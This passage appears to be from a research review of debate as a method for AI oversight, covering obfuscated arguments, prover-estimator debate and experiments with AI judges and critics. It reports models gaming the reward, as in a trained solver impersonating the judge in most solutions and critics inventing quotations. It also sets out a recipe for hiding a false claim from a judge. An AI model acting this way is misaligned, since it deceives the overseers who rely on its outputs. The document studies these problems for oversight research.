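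The debaters also have to agree on what counts as a defect before the sample is drawn. Suppose 480 modules have no description and another 60 have an outdated one. Whether most are poorly documented depends on whether an outdated description counts, and a debater who had already seen the sample could argue for whichever definition helped their case. For qualities without agreed criteria, such as suspense, the debaters may never agree on a definition.

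A larger sample also won't correct a judge's mistakes. The PCAOB separates sampling risk from the risk that an auditor examines a document and fails to notice what is wrong with it. Suppose 45% of the modules are bad, and the judge rejects all of those and one in ten of the good ones. The judge will reject 50.5% of all modules, and reading more of them will only make the judge more confident in the false conclusion that most are bad.

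### Following a false subtotal to one item

The halving game that found the clinic's overspend can also settle disputes about counts. The critic writes down how many modules are bad in the whole list, in each half, in each quarter and so on, down to single modules. If the total is too high, the author follows the false figures down this binary tree and after ten steps reaches a module that the critic wrongly called bad. A list of a million items takes about 20 steps.

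This can expose a total that is off by one, which sampling would almost certainly miss. But it makes the whole debate depend on a single item that the author chose, so it works only if the judge can reliably settle any item.

Suppose the judge misjudges 1% of modules, however well the debaters argue, and the critic claims only the 501 clearest cases. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly, the judge will still get about five of these wrong, and an author who can predict the judge will steer the dispute to one of them. The critic then loses, even if 600 modules are bad. In a random sample, the same mistakes would change the estimated share of bad modules by at most about one percentage point. Sampling is therefore better when individual verdicts are a little unreliable, while subtotals are better for costs and other exact figures.

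### Errors too small to see at one step

Subtotals can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes in the ordinary sense. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and they fail independently of each other. The planner says that each step is 99.99% reliable, which gives the plan a 90% chance of success. In fact each step is 99.9% reliable, and the plan has only a 37% chance. The debaters can halve the dispute as before, but the disagreement shrinks as they go:

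| Steps in dispute | Claimed chance of success | True chance of success | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 53.7 |
| 500 | 95.1% | 60.6% | 34.5 |
| 250 | 97.5% | 77.9% | 19.7 |
| 125 | 98.8% | 88.2% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.09 |

At the last row, the judge has to decide whether a step such as ordering an X-ray machine fails once in 10,000 attempts or once in 1,000, which nobody can tell by looking at the step. The error in the clinic's budget also shrank with each halving, but the judge could still see that $1,900 was not $2,300.

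Repeated trials don't help much. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a step that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the judge would need about 3,000 trials. Spreading those trials over randomly chosen steps would test the average reliability of all the steps, which is what matters here. But that would take as much work as carrying out the whole plan three times, which isn't feasible when the plan is to open a clinic.

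The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues saves no effort on a plan like this one, because small shifts in the individual judgements add up. A slight change in the reliability of every step can change the plan's chance of success by nearly 1,000 times as much. The number of human opinions needed to settle one disputed step grows with the square of that multiple, and would be close to 20 trillion with the figures in the written protocol. The newer prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), avoids such cases by requiring "stability", which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not overturn the conclusion.

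A planner can sometimes make a plan less sensitive by giving every step a backup, so that the step fails only if both attempts do. If each attempt is 99% reliable, both fail just once in 10,000 times, and the whole plan has a 90% chance of success. The judge then has to rule out failure rates above 1% per attempt, which takes about 300 trials instead of many thousands. This calculation assumes that the two attempts fail independently. If the main and backup suppliers of X-ray machines both buy from the same factory, one problem there could stop both, and a critic could show this by pointing to the two contracts.

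## Whether an honest debater can find the flaw

A critic has to find the two contracts among the clinic's paperwork before pointing to them. The broadest theorems about debate skip this step by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice the debaters are usually copies of one AI system, so if one can't find a flaw in the time available, the other probably can't either, and a dishonest debater can use this to win.

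### Arguments with an error that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano tightened the rules of their physics debates between people to stop dishonest debaters from evading questions or shifting the meaning of their words. Dishonest debaters could still make a long argument in which almost every step was true. Both sides knew that the conclusion was false, so at least one step had to be wrong, but neither side knew which. The honest debater can only reply to an obfuscated argument like this by saying that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which gives the judge very little basis for a decision.

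As far as they could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they studied. Finding the mistake seemed to require checking every step, because a reader couldn't tell at the early branches which half of the argument contained it. They had not systematically tested whether other experts would spot the errors, so the problem may be less severe than it looked to the participants.

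The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and depend on just as many steps. A dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater vouches for it, the other doubts it, and the steps the judge checks nearly always turn out to be right.

The simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Computers can quickly establish that such a number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. An honest debater says that the number isn't prime, and cites a test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but a debater who could always identify a false one could find a factor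 within about 2,000 rounds by repeatedly halving the range. Identifying a false claim is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work. The honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in the proof means more than a failure to find a factor. They saw no comparable difference that the honest debater could point out in the physics arguments.

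### How to hide one false claim among a thousand

Their recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose any statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and argue:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. It's the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The liar can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement. To defend A, the liar picks a statement B and argues that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Defending both claims this way produces four claims, of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

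The liar looks for a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. After repeating this many times, the liar is either defending something true or can rely on the accumulated false claims that the opponent has not challenged.

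Suppose one of the shop's 400 modules loses an order under some rare combination of conditions. Both debaters have seen thousands of similar codebases and are almost certain that this one has such a bug, but neither has found it or can produce a test that fails. The defender claims that the first 200 modules are sound and that the last 200 are too. The opponent has to guess which claim to attack, then keep guessing as that half is split down to a single module, with about a 1 in 400 chance of ending at the bad one. The judge nearly always reads a sound module, and the defender wins. In the clinic plan, the opponent didn't have to guess because adding up the costs showed which subtotal was false.

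### Small or robust

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its errors. The argument must be either small enough to search thoroughly or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Checking 30 random steps out of 1,000 would almost certainly miss a single error, but would probably find at least one if there were 100 errors.

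Such arguments can still be too long for an unaided person to understand, but they may have to be small compared with the computing used in training. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time checker using random numbers can verify. That is much less than the PSPACE or NEXP of the idealised theory. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

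One reader of their post suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the honest debater's best reason for calling the argument obfuscated may be that the approach feels messy to someone who has solved many physics problems, which a judge can't check.

A critic could also object that an answer is too obscure to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) allows this objection when an answer leaves out or blurs the steps needed to check it. As with any critique in the paper, the objection counts as valid only if a verifier with a fixed budget can confirm it from the witness supplied. This might defeat a vague obfuscated argument, but it's less clear that it would defeat one with 1,000 precisely stated steps.

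None of this favors factored evaluation. According to a reply in the post's discussion, amplification has an equivalent problem, in which someone divides a question into parts that the AI system can't answer. The results can look just like those of a good division unless somebody examines the whole tree of questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debater write out the complete argument. For code, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism beforehand. Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid that labour. One debater, the prover, still breaks a claim into smaller ones, but the other, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. The estimator only says how likely each is to be true. Slightly simplified, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works like this:

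1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. An agreed rule converts these into a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
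5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

In the shop example, an honest estimator knows that one module is bad but not which. When the prover divides the modules into four groups, the estimator says that exactly one group contains the bug and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with the estimator's original view that the codebase is unsound, so the prover gains nothing. The prover then picks a group and keeps dividing, and the estimated chance of a bug falls until it reaches 1 in 400 for a single module. If the prover bets that this estimate is too high, it gains 1/400 of the stake in 399 cases out of 400 and loses 399/400 of it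 in the other, so its average gain is zero. To do better, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the bug is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is an estimator that stops a prover from gaining by lying, on average over many questions, and that needs not much more computing power than the prover. But their bound on the extra computing contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than 10^18 for twenty. The proof also gives no practical way to build the estimator, because the construction uses true answers that are infeasible to compute. An estimator would have to be trained without them.

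### Conclusions that depend on every part

Now suppose that all 400 modules are sound, and that a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The prover knows this, but can show only that the estimator was wrong by a quarter of a percentage point about one module. Training would need about 400 debates to detect such a weak signal, and checking every module would take no longer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this.)

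Their example is a claim that most studies show a drug to be effective. If 40 of 60 studies do, at least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 40/10, or 4. The same calculation works for other claims that simply count their parts:

| Claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Two particular modules round half a cent differently | 1 of 2 | 2 |
| Most scenes in the middle third drag, as 80 of 100 do | 30 of 80 | 2.7 |
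| Most studies support the drug, as 40 of 60 do | 10 of 40 | 4 |
| Most scenes drag, as 51 of 100 do | 1 of 51 | 51 |
| All 400 modules are sound | 1 of 400 | 400 |
| All 500 steps of the clinic plan will succeed | 1 of 500 | 500 |

The protocol is much better suited to confirming a flaw that somebody has found than to certifying that a large artifact has none. A debater who has found the two rounding rules has a very stable argument, but one who wants to show that a large codebase contains no bugs does not. Neither does the author of a detective novel whose solution fails if any one of fifty alibis is false.

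Requiring arguments to be stable errs on the side of caution, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that isn't stable, but good work may fail to win approval. An author can sometimes avoid this by finding a more stable argument for the same conclusion. For a change to a codebase, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest including enough tests that the code probably works even if the estimator doubts each individual test. For mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, they suggest that debaters might supply proofs a machine can check.

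*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover gives an answer to every subclaim. The opponent then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose the prover claims that two thirds of papers support some conclusion, when no more than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers the prover counts as support don't support it. An opponent who doesn't know which ones can draw ten at random and have a 94% chance of catching at least one.

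This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can only collect people's verdicts and has no other information about how they fit together, the work needed to find a false subclaim grows at least in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of splitting. Repeatedly halving the list of 400 modules gives a ρ of 2 and about nine levels. Since 2^9 is 512, debate would save nothing over checking every module. The result supports Barnes and Christiano's view that an argument has to be small or robust.

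### A safety case that relies on stability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might work for 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, do what would take people a week or two, and send back something like a research paper. The developers would use debate to train the agent to be honest.

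The sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Buhl and colleagues assume that this process would give mostly correct answers, and they need debate, which follows only one branch, to give nearly the same answers. Obfuscated arguments would prevent that, because the full process would reach the false step and a single debate might not. They hope that prover-estimator debate solves this problem, but their case would then depend on stability. They weren't sure how to argue for stability, and left the box for that evidence blank in their diagram of the safety case.

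Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a prover might define a term differently in different subclaims without the judge noticing. And asking whether the finished paper contains false claims might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. Buhl and colleagues expected that debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper would help somewhat, but thought other methods might be needed. They did not think anyone could yet build a strong safety case from the sketch.

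### Tests of AI critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives some idea of how well AI critics find errors in practice. In its experiments, a model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, and in those three the judge's score was 7 to 16 points higher. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, and most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers.

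Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. In both, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying answers, and judges checked less for themselves after hearing the critic. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Rebuttals added nothing measurable to the critic's first statement. With only five pairings, it is still uncertain why debate helped some judges and not others.

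Training makes judging harder, because the debaters learn what persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, trained a model on maths problems using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. When the same model also learned to act as critic, the judge's accuracy held up. The best solving accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or two percentage points.

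The critics were often unreliable. Before the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Critics facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations from the solutions, although adding a rebuttal made that judge's verdicts more reliable. When the researchers trained critics on true answers, the critics learned to classify solutions correctly but made slow progress when they had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, so a debater who finds the flaw may still lose the debate.

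In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw critics learn to attack everything. They also trained debaters on maths problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Some critics agreed that a solution was right, then denounced it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These results are preliminary and come from a single training run of each protocol. The Google DeepMind researchers point out that the model could already solve most of these easier problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning.

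Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* was a cheaper experiment that imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. The main results cover 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proof. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most successful critiques brought no further measurable gain. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. To save money, Arcadia Alignment had the debaters answer without reasoning privately first. Critics often claimed several flaws that didn't exist before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them.

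In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models in prover-estimator debate, using questions about passages often several thousand words long. The models learned almost nothing. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, and such small models may have been too weak for the task.

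All of these tasks are short. A critic can read an entire programming solution or maths answer several times, and even the passages are far shorter than a 300,000-word novel. No critic in these experiments had to find a flaw in a full code repository, a long report or a long proof, so the results provide little evidence about whether a critic could find a single conflict among 400 modules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that critics might expose inconsistencies between sections of a text, but does not test this.

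Reliable answers are hard to find even for short tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that several problem sets were abandoned because the supplied answers were often wrong, and that models had already mastered others. For large artifacts, researchers could avoid this problem by planting a known flaw, such as a second rounding rule, in codebases of increasing size and measuring how often critics find it.

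## Experiments in which the judge sees only quotations

In another group of experiments, people or AI systems quote from a text that is hidden from the judge. This imitates judging a novel or a large codebase, which the judge can't read in full, unlike the answers in the debates about maths and programming. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024, so any AI models they used were much weaker than current ones. The texts were mostly film reviews and short stories, which the researchers could read in full to establish the right answers.

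### Film reviews judged one step at a time

In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested a form of factored evaluation on reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims backed by quotations. A second expert, who could use only quotations, tried to undermine each step.

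People who had not read the review then judged single steps of the argument. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims under it, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The highest accuracy it reported was 0.69, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. The method accepted one of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones.

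Even 0.69 is probably too favourable, because Ought chose the rule for combining people's estimates after seeing the results. People disagreed so much about individual steps that the choice of rule greatly affected accuracy. The best rule took nearly the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step and failed the step if that estimate was below 23%. When Ought used the median estimate instead and required 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55.

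### Flaws that quotations could not show

To study the mistakes, Ought used a simpler rule that accepted nine false claims. In eight of the nine cases, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims mentioned the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because no line in the review says that the excitement is not about politics.

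A debate could handle this case better, because the opponent could ask for the line in which the reviewer welcomes the spread of the political message, and the judge could draw a conclusion if none appeared. Ought's format did not let anyone make that request. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain objections in words, but had not tried it.

Misleading quotations are harder to deal with. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Various remarks in the review show this, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate, but Ought found them hard to condense into a short quotation.

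In Ought's description, a reader who sees only the misleading line thinks the false claim is more than 60% likely, while a reader of the whole review thinks it is less than 10% likely. It is hard to find a 200-character quotation that corrects the first reader. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but sometimes the correction was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. The same thing happened with the heroine's bracelet in the constructed novel, but these reviews were only about a page long.

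Scattered evidence also caused the method to reject true claims. Under the simpler rule it rejected 12, and in six of these cases the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small argument. One review conveyed approval of a film only through a paragraph about what the heroine puts up with, including a racist at the nursing home where she works and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. A critic trying to show that a novel drags has the same difficulty, with the evidence spread across 100,000 words. Ought expected larger arguments to help, but its experiment stopped at two levels.

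### Debates over short stories

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts that take tens of minutes to read. Most are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Bowman said in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that QuALITY's creators had checked that people couldn't answer the questions by skimming or searching for keywords.

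The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer, each with up to three short excerpts. Judges had 90 seconds and could also look at the story. They were more accurate with the excerpts than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Judges chose the right answer about 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

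Those judges could see the story briefly, but in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each debate, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in one round. The judge decided when to stop and lost points for every extra round.

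They also selected questions that a single quotation was unlikely to settle. They kept a question only if everyone who read the story without a time limit answered it correctly and most people who had only 45 seconds with the story answered it wrongly. The untimed readers also had to judge that the question needed more than one or two sentences of context. These questions are therefore closer to global flaws than most comprehension questions are.

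Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. They also needed less of the text in debates, which revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues think this is because a consultant's unsupported claims are weak evidence, while a claim that a well-informed opponent can't refute is more believable even without a quotation. The photograph game of Irving and colleagues relied on the same effect.

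Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI models. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. Both human and AI judges did much better with debate than with consultancy:

| Experiment | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
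| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The human judges in the second row did nearly as well as people who could read the story. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is encouraging, because training on a judge's verdicts tends to make models more persuasive. When Michael and colleagues tried the older GPT-4 as a debater, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The model quoted much less than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers.

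The limits of quotation explain only a minority of the errors in these debates. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in the 2023 experiment, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. The same was true of 67% of the wrongly judged debates in the 2024 experiment, mainly because the honest debater chose poor quotations, which better debaters could fix. But in 26% of the wrongly judged debates of 2024, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates that year, so these cases made up roughly 3% of all debates. The share would probably be much higher for questions about pacing or tone, because the questions in these experiments had answers that everyone who had read the stories at leisure agreed on.

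### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because explaining a quotation gives a dishonest debater a chance to mislead the judge. Extra rounds didn't help, which suggests that the debaters gained little from answering each other.

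*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports the same conclusion. On the harder questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time after hearing one side, 62.0% after hearing independently prepared cases for both sides, and 65.7% after a debate. More than half of the improvement came from hearing both sides, and the rest from letting them respond to each other.

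These results support the idea that opponents who know a text will pick out informative parts of it. They provide much less evidence about the optimists' protocols, because none of the story experiments involved halving or questioning separate copies of a debater. The judges read a short transcript and formed an overall impression.

### When the judge can read the text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, three of which used an article that the judge couldn't see. On those three, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. But every judge did best when given the article. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting it answer alone.

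So debate may have helped with stories mainly by giving the judge information. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) similarly argues that a judge without the text is a weak point of comparison, because a debate tells the judge more about the text. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most positive results for debate come from experiments with a hidden text. In its own experiments on expert-level questions with nothing hidden, judges were right only 49.2% of the time after an ordinary debate. They were right 62.1% of the time when the two models worked together to resolve their disagreement, but that method assumes that the models are trying to be honest. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that human judges can benefit from debate even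 when no text is hidden.

A method that supplies the missing information is useful to a person who has no time to read a million lines of code. The case for debate is weaker when the judge is an AI, because some models can now take in an entire novel at once. The results of Kenton and colleagues suggest giving such a judge the whole text whenever possible.

One of their comparisons is more favourable to debate. They let an AI model choose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly 88% of the time when the article was hidden from the judges. Judges were more accurate overall when they heard only that model. But when it had chosen wrongly, they were much more likely to notice if an opponent argued against it. Noticing those errors matters more than overall accuracy for finding flaws in work that is usually good.

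A judge may need only a small, relevant part of the text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested AI judges on finding mistakes in other models' answers. In one case, an answer stated that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from three passages, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but noticed the mistake once it had the passages. In a larger test, judges given the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as judges given the full source.

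These were mostly local errors, in which an answer conflicted with particular passages. Kumar and colleagues selected the relevant part by taking the text closest to the claim under examination, but no part of the constructed novel is especially close to the claim that its middle third drags. Selecting 11% of a 300,000-word novel would also leave 33,000 words.

### What a verified quotation proves

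The story experiments relied on a simple program to catch invented quotations. In the version by Khan and colleagues, the program searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified if it finds one. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

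Kenton and colleagues suspect that such a tool may be unrealistic for supervising highly capable AI systems. That concern matters less for finished artifacts, because a program can look up a line of code or a step in a plan as easily as a sentence in a story.

But a match proves only that the words occur in that order. If a novel contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the house was haunted", a debater could quote "the house was haunted" and the program would verify it. It ignores punctuation, so it would also verify a question quoted as a statement. It doesn't check whether a character is lying, so it would verify the heroine's remark that nothing has changed between her and her husband. An opponent can correct some of this by quoting more of the passage, if the length limit allows.

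An exact match also doesn't show where a passage occurs, which the judge needs to know if the critic claims that the characters end the middle third where they began. Michael and colleagues' interface partly solved this by listing all the quotations in the order they appeared in the story.

A verified quotation also does not show that a passage is typical. The program would verify a critic's quotations from ten dull scenes whether the rest of the novel was dull or lively, so verification cannot replace a random sample.

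Quotations are also poor evidence that something is absent. One question in Parrish and colleagues' experiments concerned an alien ship that wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed. The wrong answer was that it was taking them to bounty hunters, and the writer defending the right answer objected that the story never mentions any. No quotation can prove this. A program could search the whole story for "bounty hunter" and find nothing, but the other writer argued that the ship's unnamed "masters" were probably bounty hunters. The judge would still have to decide whether the story supports that reading.

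### From short stories to novels

Under the quotation limits used in 2023, one round of debate about a 300,000-word novel would reveal about 0.03% of the text. It would take more than a hundred rounds to reveal 3.5%, the share revealed in the average debate.

For some flaws, the greater length hardly matters. The debaters would have more text to search for the contradiction about the heroine's sister, but the judge would still need to read only two quotations. When the flaw is a slack middle third, any scene the judge hasn't seen could change the verdict, and there are far more of these scenes than in a short story. Khan et al. and Michael et al. both leave open how well their results extend to much larger bodies of evidence. Bowman asked what would happen if even the simplest argument for the right answer was too complex for any judge.

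The questions are also easier for reasons other than length. The researchers kept only those on which careful readers agreed, which would exclude the dispute over the slack middle. The judge knew there were two possible answers and that one was supposed to be right. Someone reviewing a codebase doesn't know whether it contains a serious flaw, and isn't given two descriptions of the flaw to choose between.

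These experiments also don't show that debate finds flaws that factored evaluation misses. Ought's 0.69 looks much worse than the 84% for debates about stories, even though the reviews were shorter. But the gap could be due to the different texts, questions and judges, or to the mistakes that Ought's experts often made in their arguments. A fair test would use the same texts and quotations for both methods, and show some judges single steps and others a whole debate.

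No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a debate over a book-length text. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used the QuALITY stories, as did *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which also used other short tasks. In 2020, Ought had hoped that its method would eventually work on entire collections of books.

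## How many excerpts a judge can combine into one verdict

Suppose an editor claims that the constructed novel's middle third is slack and shows the judge twenty slow scenes as evidence. Even if the scenes are typical of the book and the judge understands each one, the judge still has to decide what they show together. The story experiments provide little evidence about how well judges can do this, because their debaters could quote only a few sentences at a time.

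### How people put evidence together

*The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviews many kinds of memory experiment and estimates that people can keep only three to five separate items in mind at once when they can't rehearse or group them. A judge with twenty excerpts on a screen can look back at them, so remembering them is less of an obstacle than working out how they bear on each other. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005), people with experience of analysing data interpreted graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others. They did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five.

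This limit shouldn't matter to a judge who is adding up costs, because the judge only has to remember the running total. The novel is harder because the judge can't rate each scene and then forget it. A quiet dinner may drag after four others but come as a relief after a murder. Twenty scenes make 190 pairs in which one scene might change the effect of the other.

Jurors have a similar problem, and they seem to cope by turning the evidence into a story, which lets them treat dozens of facts as one connected thing. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie showed people from jury pools a film of a murder trial and asked them to talk through their decisions. Participants had arranged the testimony into a sequence of events with motives and causes, and those who chose different verdicts had constructed different stories.

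A later experiment by Pennington and Hastie, in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), tested whether verdicts depend on how easily jurors can build the story. Students heard a summary of a murder trial. The facts were the same in every version, but each side's evidence came either in the order the events happened or in the order the witnesses testified. When only the prosecution's evidence was in event order, 78% of the students voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. The figure was about 60% when both sides used the same kind of order.

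People can combine many pieces of evidence, but their verdict depends heavily on how the evidence is presented. The experiment had no known right verdict, so it measured persuasion, not accuracy. Trials also suit fitting evidence into a story, because they are about what somebody did. It is less clear that a story would help a judge weigh twenty slow scenes as evidence of a pattern in a book.

### How AI models combine facts from a long text

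AI models are very good at finding a single fact in a long text, but combining many facts has proved harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard test made up mostly of single-fact searches, as "largely saturated" for the best models.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, an early test of this. Readers of 67 novels, most of them new, wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about each book, one true and one false. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 55.8% when given the whole book. On average, models got 59.8% of the pairs that a reader could judge from one or two sentences, but 41.6% of those that required reasoning about the whole book. People who had read the books agreed with the true/false labels on 148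 of 152 individual claims.

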